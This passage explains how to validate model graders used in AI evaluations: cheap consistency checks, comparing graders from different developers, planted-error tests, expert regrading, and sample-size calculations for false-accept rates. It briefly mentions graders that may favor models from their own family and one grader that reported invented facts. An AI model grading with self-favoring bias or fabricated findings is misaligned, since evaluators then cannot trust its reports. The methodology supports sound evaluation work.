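DeShong and colleagues suggest running a series of inexpensive checks on model graders before involving experts. The evaluator first looks for missing, impossible or constant scores, then compares graders from different developers and tests whether any of them favors models from its own family. When they tried this on graders for an AI coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students, they found that some of the coach's responses had been cut off, and that one grader was reporting invented facts in the responses that no other grader found. They suggest that experts then grade independently, without seeing the models' scores, but they have not yet done this step.

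Graders from different developers are less likely to share errors, though they may have been trained on much of the same text. *TCSAlgBench* grades its proofs with GPT-5.5 and rescores them with Claude Opus 4.8. When the two disagree, an expert can quickly find out which is wrong. Experts should also read a random sample of the proofs on which the graders agree, to check for shared errors.

Planted errors, which Farrow and colleagues used to test rubrics, can also test model graders. Ospanov and colleagues made their olympiad set by adding mistakes to correct solutions that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. Such a test also needs correct solutions, or a grader that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

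Errors planted by a model can make a grader look better than it is. When Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors, the graders' weighted kappa was about 0.07 higher than on the human-made set. Even well-made planted errors may differ from the mistakes that models make naturally.

The most direct way to check a model grader is to have experts regrade a random sample of real responses. These should be AI-written, because in BenGER a model grader compared well with human graders on human-written solutions but not on AI-written ones.

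### How many responses experts must grade

Suppose that an evaluator expects a false-accept rate of about 5% and wants to measure it to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. If *a* is the expected rate and *d* is the margin of error, the number of wrong responses needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *a*(1 − *a*) / *d*²

which gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 457 after rounding up. A false accept can only happen on a wrong response, so correct responses in the sample don't count toward the 457. The total that experts must grade therefore depends on how often the model is wrong:

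| Share of responses that are wrong | Responses experts must grade |
|---|---|
| 80%, as in the perovskite study | about 570 |
| 50% | about 910 |
| 10% | about 4,570 |

These totals assume that every response answers a different question. Several responses to one question often contain the same mistake, so they provide less information than the same number of responses to different questions.

For short science questions, collecting a few hundred expert grades may be feasible. For research proofs, First Proof's referees needed about a day and a half per submission, so grading 457 wrong proofs would take one person almost three working years. A sample of 50 would be more realistic but would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Even if the model rejected all 50, its false-accept rate could be as high as 7%.

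Experts' mistakes can also distort the estimated false-accept rate, especially when most responses are correct. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are correct, and experts wrongly reject 5% of those, or 45. If the model grader rightly accepts these 45, they will look like false accepts. If it also accepts five of the 100 wrong responses, its apparent false-accept rate is 50 out of 145, or 34%, when its true rate is 5%. A second expert should therefore review every response that the first expert rejected and the model accepted.
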